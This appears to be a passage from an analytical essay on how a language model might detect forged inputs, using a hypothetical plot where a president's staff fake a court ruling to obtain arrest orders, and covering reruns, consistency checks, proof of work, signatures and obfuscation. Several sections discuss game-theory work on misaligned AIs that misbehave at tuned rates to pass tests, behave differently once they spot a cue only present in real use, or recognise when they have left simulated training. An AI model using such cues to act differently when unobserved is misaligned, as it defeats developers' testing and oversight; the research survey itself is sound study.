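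The same thing is possible with text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks writing as a machine's. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, a watermark can be undetectable, meaning that no efficient program without the secret key can tell marked text from the model's ordinary output, even if it chooses the prompts. The survey adds that marked and ordinary text can't be statistically identical. If the official's staff wrote their ruling with such a model, whoever held the key could recognise the text, but the model reading it could not.

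Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a related result about language models in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They consider a program trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If the program is large enough, no detector below a given size can tell k tokens of its output from its training text with more than a small chosen advantage. In the proof, a successful detector could be used to improve the program, because making the passages it flags less likely would improve the predictions by a calculable amount. So if a slightly larger program predicts hardly any better, no such detector exists.

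This does not give the staff a practical method. The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, and the running time it allows grows faster than exponentially with k. The staff would also need a program that had learned from a large collection of this court's rulings. The theorem does show that a detector's size matters, because a forger with a much larger program may leave differences that a smaller detector can't find.

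Cao and Vempala also give a case where imitation fails. To complete a sentence about the prime factors of 49990139543, a program must factor the number. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this on an ordinary computer when the number is large enough. A forger who chooses the number can start with two primes and multiply them. The forger cannot do this if the model chooses the number, although anyone could check a correct answer by multiplication.

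### What reruns do

Even an excellent detector can fail if the controller keeps trying. Suppose a model catches a forgery 99% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that it catches the forgery on all of 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the controller has a 95% chance of at least one run in which the model misses it. An even chance takes 69 runs. If the model's detection rate improved to 99.9%, the controller would need about 3,000 runs for the same 95% chance, which may still be inexpensive.

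Testers can use this arithmetic too. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that misbehaves in 1% of cases, which would pass 1,000 independent tests less than once in 20,000 attempts. They call this reasoning naive because it assumes that the AI misbehaves at a fixed rate and doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test.

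The assumption of independence is just as doubtful for the official's staff. If a ruling cites an article that the country repealed years ago, the model may catch the mistake every time. An average detection rate of 99% can lead to very different results depending on how it comes about.

| How the model catches 99% on average | Chance of at least one miss in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| It catches every forgery in 99% of runs, independently | 95% |
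| It always catches 90% of forgeries, and catches the other 10% in 90% of runs | 10% |
| It always catches 99% of forgeries and never catches the other 1% | 1% |

But the staff can correct the file between runs. If it contains five flaws and the model names one each time it refuses, they can succeed on the sixth run, as long as their corrections introduce no new flaws. A model that explains its refusals therefore saves them hundreds of runs. They will keep failing only if the file has a flaw they can't find or fix.

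Reruns help honest users too. If a model wrongly rejects genuine files 10% of the time, and its errors are independent across runs, it will reject the same genuine file twice in a row only 1% of the time. But if it rejected the file because of something in it, such as a new clerk's writing style, it will probably reject it again.

Reruns can even leave a smooth session with no value as evidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rulings are forgeries, and the model catches 99% of forgeries on each run and never raises a false alarm. If the model checks each ruling once, all 990 genuine rulings pass, along with an average of 0.1 forgeries, so a ruling that passes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being forged. If the forgers instead rerun the model until it notices nothing, all ten forgeries eventually pass, and that chance rises to 1%, the same as before the model checked anything.

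### Agents that cannot know which run they are in

Game theorists say an agent has *imperfect recall* if it forgets things it once knew. In the extreme case, *absentmindedness*, it may face the same decision several times without knowing whether it has done so before. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of an AI that must act in the real world without knowing how it acted in simulation.

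Philosophers disagree about what probabilities such an agent should assign. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* points out that most of the rival rules agree if the agent can be in a given state only once. The model that has noticed nothing wrong meets this condition, because the staff stop after that run. The paper also considers a device that simulates an agent's situation, with further simulations nested inside. If the device starts each new simulation with a probability of 99%, an agent about to act should assign a 1% chance to being at the real, outermost level.

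Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study how a developer could exploit forgetting. The developer doesn't know whether an AI shares its aims. It runs N tests that look just like the real task, wipes the AI's memory after each, and puts the AI to work only if it behaves well every time. A misaligned AI gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the developer rejects it. Because the AI can't distinguish the runs, it must behave well with the same probability in all of them. Its best choice is:

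N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With ten tests and R = 1, it behaves well 45% of the time and passes all ten about once in 2,700 attempts. Its chance of passing falls as the number of tests grows.

Kovařík and colleagues consider a milder case, in which the AI does not mind behaving well. The developer runs 1,000 tests and then uses the AI 10,000 times. The AI's best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it misbehaves ten times on average during use. Because the AI forgets, the tests catch most such AIs, and the rest misbehave only rarely.

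These models assume that the AI understands the set-up and calculates well, but the calculation can be very hard even with full information. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a commercial program that guarantees the best strategy. It finished only 28% of 61 sample problems within the time limit.

The models also assume that tests and real tasks look the same. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes a case where this is easy to arrange. Two donors each submit a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation, and the program cannot tell a trial run from the real one. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the organiser would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems for the trial runs.

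The coup plotters can exploit forgetting as the developer can. If a model that can't recognise the forged ruling agrees to draft the arrest orders in 1% of sessions, staff who run 300 sessions have a 95% chance of getting them at least once. Refusing at random therefore offers little protection. The model could refuse in every session, but then it would also refuse a real court.

A clue that appears in only one of the two settings changes this. Chen and colleagues let the AI see unreliable hints about whether it is in a test. With enough tests, the developer still catches almost every misaligned AI, as long as every hint the AI could see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. Kovařík and colleagues consider a "smoking gun" that can occur only in real use. The AI may behave well until it sees one, in which case no number of tests will expose it.

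To avoid helping a coup, a model could use the same strategy and refuse to draft arrest orders until it receives evidence that a forger could not have produced. Rerunning the model would not help the staff, because they could never supply that evidence. But the model would also refuse genuine requests that lack it. If only 1% of genuine cases contain such evidence, the model would refuse the real court 99 times out of 100.

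## Consistency checks and how a forger can survive them

At the end of *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes offered a test for telling waking life from dreams. He argued that memory connects waking events with each other and with the rest of a person's life, but never does this for dreams. If a man suddenly appeared and just as suddenly vanished, and Descartes couldn't see where he came from or went, Descartes would reasonably take him for a phantom. He felt sure he was awake when he knew where and when he encountered things and could connect them, without a break, to the rest of his life. If he checked something with his senses, memory and understanding and found no conflict, he thought he should not doubt it at all.

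A language model can apply only part of this test. In a new session it usually remembers nothing of the previous one, so a court ruling dated last week appears from nowhere, much as the phantom did. The same is true of any other event dated after its training, real or invented. Any notes the operator keeps from earlier sessions reach the model through its context, so the controller can fabricate them.

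Thomas Hobbes, one of the book's first critics, asked whether a person could dream that their dream fitted a long series of past events. Descartes replied in *Objections III and IV, and Replies* that a dreamer may dream of such a connection but can't really make one, and will easily recognise the mistake on waking. The model may never get the chance to recognise its mistake, because the official's staff can close the session once they have the arrest orders. Descartes also conceded that an atheist could use the test but could not be certain that passing it was enough. His own certainty depended on a God who does not deceive.

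*Problems of Philosophy*, a set of questions for a philosophy course, quotes Hobbes's version of the test. When awake, he often noticed how absurd his dreams were, and this satisfied him that he was not dreaming, "though when I dream, I think myself awake". Dreamers also have the impression that everything fits together, so that impression is weak evidence of being awake. Similarly, a model may find no contradiction because it has not checked thoroughly enough.

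### Forgeries that somebody can explore

Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) gives a reason to think that a coherent forgery would be very hard to produce. Philosophers usually grant that scientists could deceive a brain in a vat "in principle", but Dennett remarks that a steel ladder to the moon is possible in the same sense. He says the difficulty starts when the scientists let the brain move a finger through imaginary sand, because how the sand should feel depends on how the finger moves. They can't calculate the right sensations fast enough, and there are too many to prepare and store in advance.

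Dennett calls this a combinatorial explosion. He compares it to the problem faced by some French novelists who had readers toss a coin after each chapter to choose between two versions of the next. For each reader to get eleven chapters, the novelist must write 2,047. Dennett concludes that we are not brains in vats.

*Dennett's Consciousness Explained Prelude*, a reader's notes on the chapter, complains that Dennett calls the necessary bandwidth impossible without giving any numbers. A commenter replied that the argument was about having to anticipate every observation the brain could make, not about bandwidth.

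The two readings have different implications for a language model. Text takes very little bandwidth, so on the first reading the argument gives a model almost no protection. Dennett says that making a counterfeit coin is easy, but that producing all the nerve signals of a coin that a sceptic can scratch, ring and taste is beyond human technology. A court ruling, genuine or forged, reaches the model as text, so the staff only have to write text to forge one.

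A forger doesn't have to anticipate much. A model that has called a tool usually does nothing until the result arrives, so the forger can spend an hour on a reply and timestamp it two seconds after the request. The forger only has to write replies to requests the model makes. But the forger can still go wrong, because each new reply must agree with the earlier ones and with any other information the model has.

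### What a model can check

The simplest check is whether the inputs agree with each other. If a hearing is dated Tuesday in a court ruling and Wednesday in a newspaper report, at least one of them is wrong. A set of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so a thousand facts contain 499,500 such pairs, and one more fact adds another thousand.

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, an online essay on testing AI systems, compares the forger's job to writing fiction. The author has to keep track of everything, while the reader needs to spot only one plot hole. It adds that conflicts can also involve three or more facts. For example, the claims that a court has seven judges, that five judges joined the majority, and that three dissented can't all be true, although any two of them could be.

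Most facts have nothing to do with each other, so the forger has fewer pairs to keep consistent than the total count of pairs suggests. The forger can also use mostly genuine material, which is already about as consistent as real records are, and then has to check only the pairs that include an invented fact.

| Facts in the model's context | All pairs | Pairs that include at least one of 10 invented facts |
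|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 945 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,945 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 99,945 |

When the number of facts grows tenfold, the number of pairs a forger must keep consistent grows about a hundredfold in a wholly invented world, but only about tenfold in a lightly edited one.

A model can also compare its inputs with what it learned in training. Forgers who fabricate a court ruling may not know that the court numbers its paragraphs, or that one of the judges whose signatures they forged died several years ago.

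A model with tools can ask questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Detectives interview suspects separately because people who have agreed on a story have rarely agreed on every detail. The model might ask the clerk for the name of the person who read the ruling aloud, then compare the answer with the caption of a newspaper photograph of the reading.

Such questions work best if the forger can't predict them. *If This Were a Test* argues that when an AI varies its approach at random, the forger can't rely on a few prepared façades and must fake everything the AI might look at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model might ask any of 200 questions and the staff have good answers ready for 150. If the model picks ten at random, the staff will have to improvise at least once in about 95% of sessions. Real models are more predictable. They choose their words partly at random,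 but somebody who runs the weights can switch most of that randomness off, and the model will then ask much the same questions every time.

### Why one lie requires others

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes real environments as "overdetermined", meaning that many constraints determine each fact at once. Accounts have to balance, prices respond to markets, and sales follow the seasons. Someone who lies about one fact must therefore lie about others that depend on it.

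The essay's main example is the date. Suppose that on Thursday 10 December 2026 a controller wants a model with web access to believe that it is 10 July. A filter could change "December" to "July" on every page the model opens. But 10 July 2026 was a Friday, so any page that gave the weekday would be wrong, and the model could work this out by arithmetic. Even if the controller corrected the weekdays, online shops would still be promoting Christmas products, and weather reports from northern Europe would mention snow. Football leagues that start in August would have played a dozen or more matches, and owners of a phone launched in September would be complaining about its battery.

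The controller might have another AI rewrite all these pages, but according to the essay, the rewritten websites would still have to agree with each other. Some sites also publish the equivalent of a cryptographic signature on the date, which editing can't reproduce. Faking a war would be just as hard, because a real one affects share prices, flight routes and public events as well as the news.

How well this protection works depends on the lie. If the controller moves the date by one day, the Christmas products and the snow can stay the same. A private meeting between two judges might leave no public trace, so inventing one would require almost no other changes.

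How much detail a simulation needs also depends on how closely anyone looks. Chalmers, in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, considers a bowl of ice that melts over a day. If nobody watches, a simulator can use a simple model that gives the temperature of the water afterwards. If someone watches the ice melt, the simulator needs a more detailed model, and images that scientists may analyse later require a far more detailed one. Simplifying a hurricane is risky even if nobody is looking at it, because it leaves traces on everything around it that could reveal the shortcut. Chalmers adds that simulators who control which observations occur, and when, can use much simpler models. The official's staff have a good deal of this control because they choose the AI model's tools.

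### How forgers avoid contradictions

Dennett's argument assumes a victim who explores freely. He notes that people who hallucinate typically marvel at what they see without probing it, and he thinks a detailed hallucination may require this passivity. A forger can also prepare less if the victim is predictable. Potemkin could limit the show villages he prepared for Catherine the Great as long as she kept to her itinerary, and a card magician can make somebody believe they chose a card freely when only one was available.

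The staff can steer a model in a similar way. Their system prompt might tell it to verify any ruling by entering the case number in the court's registry. The model would then carry out a real check, but one that the staff had chosen and prepared for.

Dennett also describes a party game that shows how a forger can cope without preparation. One guest leaves the room, believing that someone will tell the others a dream, and returns to reconstruct it by asking yes-or-no questions. In fact, nobody tells a dream. The others answer yes if the question's last letter is in the first half of the alphabet and no otherwise, unless that would contradict an earlier answer. A bizarre story usually emerges, and most of its content comes from the guest's own questions.

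A language model playing the court's clerk could do this more skilfully. Asked whether Judge Moreno presided, it could say yes unless something earlier ruled that out. An open question such as "Who presided?" would help it less. The party game sometimes fails immediately, as when the guest asks whether the dream is word for word the story of *War and Peace* and hears yes. The model being tested could likewise ask the clerk to confirm something it knows to be false. A careful clerk would say that it had no record of it, which an honest clerk might also say.

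It is even easier for a forger to refuse to answer, by claiming that the registry is down for maintenance, the judgment is sealed, or the security service has blocked foreign websites. None of these replies reveals anything about the hearing. But *If This Were a Test* notes that a forger who refuses one query must also refuse similar ones, since withholding a document is useless if the model can find it on another site. Real services also fail. If the genuine registry is unavailable 2% of the time and forgers claim an outage half the time, an outage multiplies the odds of forgery by 25. That is strong evidence, but it would raise a 1-in-1,000 suspicion to only about 2.4%.

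A forger can also explain an oddity away. If the ruling relies on an article that parliament repealed in 2019, the staff can add a footnote that parliament restored it this spring. In a short file, that takes one sentence. If the model can look things up, the staff must also invent a bill, a vote and some speeches, each of which might conflict with something else.

### Contradictions in genuine records

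Real records also contain contradictions, so detection is harder than the comparison with fiction suggests. Reporters misspell names, clerks type the wrong date, and early reports of a hearing disagree about how many people the order covers. A file of a thousand facts has about 500,000 pairs of facts, so if only one pair in 100,000 conflicts by mistake, a genuine file contains about five contradictions. The model may add more by miscounting or misreading. The large number of pairs therefore produces false alarms as well as making forgery harder.

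How strongly a contradiction suggests forgery therefore depends on how often genuine files contain one. Suppose a model finds at least one apparent contradiction in 80% of forged rulings and 30% of genuine ones, and 1% of all rulings are forged. Finding a contradiction then raises the chance of forgery from 1% to about 2.6%, while finding none lowers it to about 0.3%.

A model could do better by considering what kind of mistake it has found. A judge's name might be misspelled in almost any file, but a ruling signed years after the judge died is much harder to explain. Agreement can also be suspicious, because four reporters who attended the same hearing would normally differ on small points. Four reports that match in every detail may have a single author, which could be a forger or a news agency whose story all four papers printed.

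### Memory after training has ended

Memory works best as a check on things that can't change, such as what the court decided in 2015. It is much less useful for recent events. The ruling in the coup plot is deliberately recent, since the official wants to arrest the legislators now. A model whose training ended a year ago has no memory of last week that could contradict a forged account of it.

What a model learned in training can also mislead it. In the year after training, a judge may retire, parliament may amend the law on detention, and the court may change the format of its case numbers. A genuine ruling would then differ from what the model learned in three ways. A model that treats the end of its training as the present will mistake many genuine documents for fakes, as Google's Gemini 3 did when it rejected the correct year.

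The model can be wrong even about the last months before its training ended. People keep writing about an event for years, so the model has read only the earliest accounts of recent events, and those tend to contain the most errors. It may be quite sure of a vote count that newspapers corrected a week later.

The model should weigh a conflict by how likely the fact was to change. A new judge on the court is unremarkable after a year. A ruling is more suspicious if it quotes a well-known 2015 judgment as saying the opposite of what the model remembers, though the model could be misremembering. The staff can avoid such conflicts fairly easily by copying quotations from the court's real judgments.

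### The ruling in a single prompt

In the simplest version of the plot, the staff put the ruling, the four newspaper reports and the clerk's confirmation into one message. Suppose these contain 80 facts, or 3,160 pairs of facts. The model can look for contradictions and search its memory, but it has no tools for asking questions.

The staff can run the same checks before they send the file, even using the same model. They could ask it in one session to proofread a draft judgment for inconsistencies, and in another which judges sit on the court and what the constitution says about detaining legislators. It won't remember having helped. They may still miss something, because they don't know everything the model knows and can't ask about what hasn't occurred to them. But they can remove most of the mistakes it would easily notice.

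A genuine file might look slightly less consistent than a forged one, since nobody would have checked the newspapers against the ruling. The model could still detect a forgery that staff hadn't proofread. If they had proofread it, the model would learn very little from the lack of contradictions. It could reply that it needs to see more before drafting anything, which would briefly delay a real government and require forgers to write another document.

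### The ruling with open web access

If the model can search the web freely but every page still passes through the staff's hands, their easiest option is to deliver the real web with the four forged reports inserted. But the real web would not fit the story. A ruling that allowed a president to detain opposition legislators would lead every front page in the country, yet the model would find it in only four newspapers. One of the supposedly detained legislators might be giving a live interview. The court's calendar might list no hearing that day, and a foreign university's website might announce a lecture by the presiding judge at the time of the supposed hearing.

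To fix this, the staff would have to add the ruling to every page that should mention it and remove whatever contradicts it, without knowing in advance which pages those were. They could have a language model edit each page as the model under attack requests it, but then the edited pages would have to agree with each other, as with the false date.

The staff might do better with a smaller lie, such as a secret ruling, which nobody would expect to see on the front pages. But they would have to drop their four newspaper reports, and without those the model would have less reason to believe them. Or they could say the ruling was issued an hour ago, when even a real one might not yet appear in search results. A model that treated missing search results as proof of forgery would also reject real rulings that were too new to appear.

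An AI with open access can tell a genuine ruling from a forged one far better than an AI given a single prompt, at least when the ruling is ordinary, public and a few days old. A genuine ruling would have left hundreds of traces, including statements from the legislators' lawyers and reactions abroad, and some of these would conflict on details. Forging them all would take a president's staff a great deal of work, though less than before language models could write them.

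If the ruling is only an hour old, the model could offer to look again tomorrow. The staff might object that the legislators meet tonight, but a real government in a real emergency might say the same. Descartes conceded that the need to act often forces people to decide before they have time to examine things so carefully. If the staff agree to wait, they can send the next message, dated tomorrow, as soon as they have written tomorrow's front pages, because the model does nothing between messages.

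## Facts that are costly to forge

A president's staff can fake tomorrow's front pages in an evening, because a newspaper report is only text. Some texts take an enormous amount of computing to produce, or require a secret the staff don't have. A model that received one of these would learn something about the world outside, even if the staff had invented everything else in its context.

### A world too large to fake

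In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised a plan for keeping a powerful AI obedient. Its developers would put it through a series of simulated worlds, so that it could never be sure it had reached the real one and would always behave as if it were still in training. Soares thought this would fail because the real world differs from any simulation the developers could build. He asked each reader to imagine slow-witted aliens running a copy of the reader's mind through nested simulations, and to consider how that copy would know when it had got out.

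Soares's answer is mostly about size. The real world is the first place large enough to contain a plausible account of how the AI and its operators came to exist. It also has far more computing power than the AI uses, which the AI can confirm by experiment. Soares mentions fluid dynamics, presumably because simulating turbulent water in detail takes a lot of computation.

He also points to the world's reactions to the AI. If a superintelligent AI trades on a stock market, people will make a billion trades in response within a day. The developers could easily invent a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that respond to it with human intelligence.

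Soares granted that someone who understood such an AI's mind well enough could, in principle, deceive it by falsifying the results of its checks.

These signs distinguish the real world from a small, closed simulation, but the official's staff aren't running one. Their model did come from a world with chip factories and stock markets, and they can let it see any part of that world. Language models have also made intelligent-looking reactions much easier to produce than in 2022.

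### What each kind of proof establishes

Soares suggested that an AI unsure whether its computing power was real could test it by factoring a large number. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, is the product of two 135-digit primes. Weis found them with Claude and published them in *RSA-896* (2026). According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (years of computing on one graphics chip), so roughly 1,100 chips must have been running at once.

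If a model picks a number of this kind and receives the correct factors, then somebody did the computation, already knew the factors, or has a better method than the public one. RSA-896 no longer works as a test because anyone can copy its factors. A random number is usually easier to factor than a product of two equally long primes, so the model would have to choose a longer random number. Even then, the correct factors would show only that somebody had a lot of computing power, and a president's office could rent a thousand chips.

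A *digital signature* can give more evidence of a document's origin. The court creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Its computer uses the private key and the exact text of a ruling to calculate a long number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the text, and the check fails if even a comma has changed. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this text. It doesn't show when they signed it. It also doesn't show that the judges agreed, since a clerk with access to the key could sign a forgery.

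*Proof of work* shows that somebody used computing power on a particular record. The best-known example is Bitcoin, a digital currency that records payments in a chain of blocks. Each block includes a *hash* of the previous one, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the data changes at all. To add a block, "miners" keep changing a spare number in it until the block's hash falls below a target. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error, and each attempt has only a small chance of success (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Keeps Average Block Time Near 10 Minutes*, 2026). Checking a finished block requires computing its hash only once. The chain is weaker evidence of dates, because miners write the timestamps themselves.

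A *public randomness beacon* publishes a new, signed random number at regular intervals. The US standards agency NIST has run one that publishes every minute. Since nobody can predict these numbers, a ruling that quotes the one from noon on Tuesday must date from then or later, possibly much later, because anyone can quote an old number. To prove that the ruling is no newer than it claims, the court could put the ruling's hash into a Bitcoin block, which would show that the text existed before the block did. But forgers can do both of these things too, so the two methods can prove when a text was written without proving that it is genuine.

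*Certificate logs* help expose false claims about who owns a key. A website's certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a certain public key belongs to that site. If an authority signed a false certificate for the court's website, the staff could pose as the court. Authorities therefore enter new certificates in public logs, which the court can search for any it never requested. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single signed hash covers the whole log. Proving that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one takes only about 30 hashes.

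An entry in the log shows that the certificate is public, but not that the website's content is true. The system also relies on everybody seeing the same log. People can compare copies to catch an operator who shows different versions to different readers, but a model whose every input is controlled has nobody to compare with.

### The price of a day of Bitcoin blocks

Bitcoin's *difficulty* measures how many attempts a block takes. On 27 November 2026 it was 145.09 trillion, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Each unit of difficulty stands for 2³² attempts, or about 4.3 billion, so the average block takes:

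145.09 × 10¹² × 2³² ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ attempts

Miners around the world were making about 1.04 × 10²¹ attempts a second. At that rate, they find a block every ten minutes, or 144 a day.

Miners' income gives a rough idea of what this work costs, because miners tend to switch off machines that lose money. A forger who owned the machines would also give up that income, since nobody else would accept the forged blocks. Each block paid 3.125 bitcoins, and fees had recently added 0.61% to that. At $59,864 per bitcoin, the total is about $188,000 a block.

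| What the forger wants to show | Attempts needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One new block | 6.2 × 10²³ | $188,000 |
| A day of new blocks (144) | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | $27 million |
| Two weeks of new blocks (2,016) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | $380 million |
| The real chain, cut off at an earlier date | None | Nothing |

The cost rises and falls with the price of bitcoin. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) gives a revenue figure for early November that works out to about $35 million a day for the whole network.

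The forger also needs the mining machines. A forger with 1% of the world's mining capacity would take a hundred days to produce a day of blocks. The delay might not matter, because the forger can do the work between two messages to the AI and give the blocks any timestamps that fit.

Forging a chain takes much less computation if the model only counts blocks. Bitcoin's rules recalculate the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes, so a forger who dates the blocks further apart can lower the difficulty by up to a factor of four each time. A forger who starts again from the beginning of the chain can keep it near the minimum. Machines making 10¹⁵ attempts a second would need about 20 years to find one block at the current difficulty, but near the minimum they could produce 900,000 blocks in four seconds. At ten minutes each, those blocks would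 represent 17 years of history. The model therefore has to add up the work in the chain.

The AI also can't treat every fall in Bitcoin's mining difficulty as a sign of forgery. The real difficulty fell by about 20% between October 2025 and June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

The last row of the table matters most for deception about dates. The controller who wants a model to think it is 10 July when it is really December can show it the real chain up to the last block from 10 July. All the work in those blocks is genuine. The same trick works with a beacon or a log, because an old entry stays valid and the model can't see that later ones exist. To make July look like December, the controller would need 153 days of new blocks, which would cost about $4 billion at late-November rates. A model can therefore use proof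 of work to establish that the date is no earlier than a certain day, but not that it is no later.

### Hard problems that become easier

All these estimates assume that the problem is as hard as the model estimates. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had factored was 829 bits long. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu then factored one of 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Weis, a single researcher using an AI and idle GPUs, factored one of 896 bits, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). A model trained before that September might wrongly conclude from the factors of an 896-bit number that a government had made an extraordinary effort to find them.

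The keys in common use are much longer. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, attributes the new records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. If RSA-896 took 30 GPU-years, a 2048-bit number would take about a trillion. Older 1024-bit keys are in more danger because Google DeepMind's AI agents have reduced the cost of forging signatures made with them (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Newer designs can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers.

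A model should therefore assume that its knowledge of which computations are hard can go out of date, like its knowledge of who sits on the court. But a controller can hide later news by showing the model an old chain, including news that somebody has broken a signature scheme. A thief could keep a copy of the weights until the cryptography the model knows was obsolete, then tell the model that the year was still 2026.

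### Checking without the controller's tools

Whoever runs a "verify signature" tool can make it return "valid" every time. If the controller runs the tool, the model can rely only on arithmetic it does in its own reasoning.

It can check factors this way. The digits of Weis's two primes add up to 638 and 623, which leave remainders of 8 and 2 when divided by 9. The product should leave the same remainder as 8 × 2 = 16, which is 7. The digits of RSA-896 add up to 1,222, which does leave 7. About one wrong answer in nine would pass this test by luck. If the model instead compares remainders after dividing by a six-digit prime that it picks at random, a wrong answer will pass less than once in a thousand times. (The staff can still cheat if resets have taught them which prime it will pick.)

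Hashes are much harder to check. At the current difficulty, a Bitcoin block's hash begins with at least 19 zeros out of 64 characters, but the staff can type a number like that. To catch them, the model must recalculate the hash from the block, which takes 192 rounds of arithmetic, and a mistake in any round makes the result wrong. If the model gets each round right 99.9% of the time, it has about an 83% chance of calculating one block's hash correctly and about a one in a trillion chance of doing so for every block in a day.

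Checking a signature on a long document has the same problem, because it starts with hashing the text. Hashing a ruling of 30,000 characters takes about 30,000 rounds.

A mistake in these calculations can make a genuine proof look invalid but almost never makes a forgery look valid, so when a model checks proofs by hand, its errors will mostly be false alarms. GPT-6 Astra's suspicion of the file whose fingerprint had "63" characters was a simple case. A model can reduce the problem by repeating a failed check before drawing any conclusion, though the check may fail every time if the hash is long.

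### Where the model gets its keys

Even if the model can check signatures perfectly, the staff can create a new pair of keys in a second, sign the forged ruling and add the public key to the file under the court's name. The signature will then be valid. The model can notice the deception only if it already knows the court's real key, and because the staff control all its inputs, it can only have learned that key in training.

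A 2048-bit RSA public key has 617 digits, and some newer kinds have 64 characters. Models are more likely to memorise an exact string if their training text repeats it many times, and the key of one country's constitutional court is unlikely to appear that often. A model might more plausibly remember the keys of a few large certificate authorities and follow a chain of signatures from one of them to the court. The model would then have to trust that authority, and a government may be able to pressure an authority in its own country, or may run one.

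Memory from training protects the model against a customer or a thief who can't change the weights, but not against the developer, who could have planted a false key in the training text. It can also cause a false alarm. If the court has replaced its key since the model was trained, a genuine ruling signed with the new one will fail the check. The court could have signed the new key with the old one, but an honest official might not think to include that signature in the file.

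### Genuine proofs around a forged ruling

The staff can avoid nearly all of these difficulties by forging nothing except the ruling. In a *relay*, they pass genuine data through to the model and change only selected items. They could connect the model to the real Bitcoin chain, beacon and certificate logs. The model would correctly conclude that the date was right, the world contained vast computing power and the newspapers' certificates were valid. The staff wouldn't have to spend the $27 million needed to forge a day of blocks.

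The newspapers' certificates wouldn't protect their articles either. A secure connection protects a web page only until it reaches the operator's software. The staff can then rewrite the article before the model sees it, and the connection leaves no signature on the text that the model could check.

A proof can defeat relay only if it covers the words of the ruling itself. The court's signature would do this if the model knew the key. The staff can't forge the signature, but they can leave it out and say that the court was in a hurry. The omission is more suspicious when genuine rulings rarely reach the model unsigned. Suppose 1% of rulings are forged and no forgery carries a valid signature. If 95% of genuine rulings arrive with signatures, a missing one raises the chance of forgery from 1% to about 17%. If only 10% arrive with signatures, the chance rises to about 1.1%. The 10% figure may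 be closer to present practice, because software often extracts the text from a signed file and discards the rest.

A private channel to the court would be better still, because the model could use it to check whether the ruling was genuine. But private communication needs a secret key, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read everything it computes, including the key.

### A sealed home for a digital mind

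In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way for human minds running as software to keep such secrets. Whoever controls the hardware could copy these people, rewind them or put them in horrible conditions. Christiano wanted them to have a virtual home where they could control what they saw and heard, store things safely, and use their own computers to check signatures or hold encrypted conversations.

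His method relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but hides how it works. More exactly, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The person and the home would run under an obfuscated controller with a secret key inside it:

1. The operator gives the controller the person's encrypted state and any new input.
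2. The controller checks its own signature on the state, to make sure nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.
3. It runs the person and the home for one step.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state and returns it, along with anything the person chose to send out.

The operator never sees the decrypted state, but a malicious operator can still stop the program, run several copies of it, or return it to an earlier state.

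This would answer the objection about tools for a language model, because the home could contain a calculator that the staff couldn't touch. If somebody also put the court's public key in the home before sealing it, the model could send the court an encrypted question and recognise a genuine reply. The staff could block the exchange but not fake it. They could still forge anything from a source whose key the model didn't have.

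Christiano estimated that obfuscation would slow a computation by a factor of roughly ten billion, which would stretch one second of thought to more than 300 years. He hoped to obfuscate only the controller and do most of the computation with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. He would not have been surprised if further research reduced the final slowdown to a factor of two, though he also found a factor of 10,000 plausible.

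Researchers have since run small language models under homomorphic encryption. In *Cachemir* (2026), Llama-3-8B takes 1.61 minutes to produce each token. If the model would produce 100 tokens a second without encryption, that is almost 10,000 times slower. In most such systems, the user's computer has to help with every token. Kanpak and Unat removed this need in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), so their system is closer to a mind that runs by itself. It takes more than four hours to produce a 20-token reply with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019.

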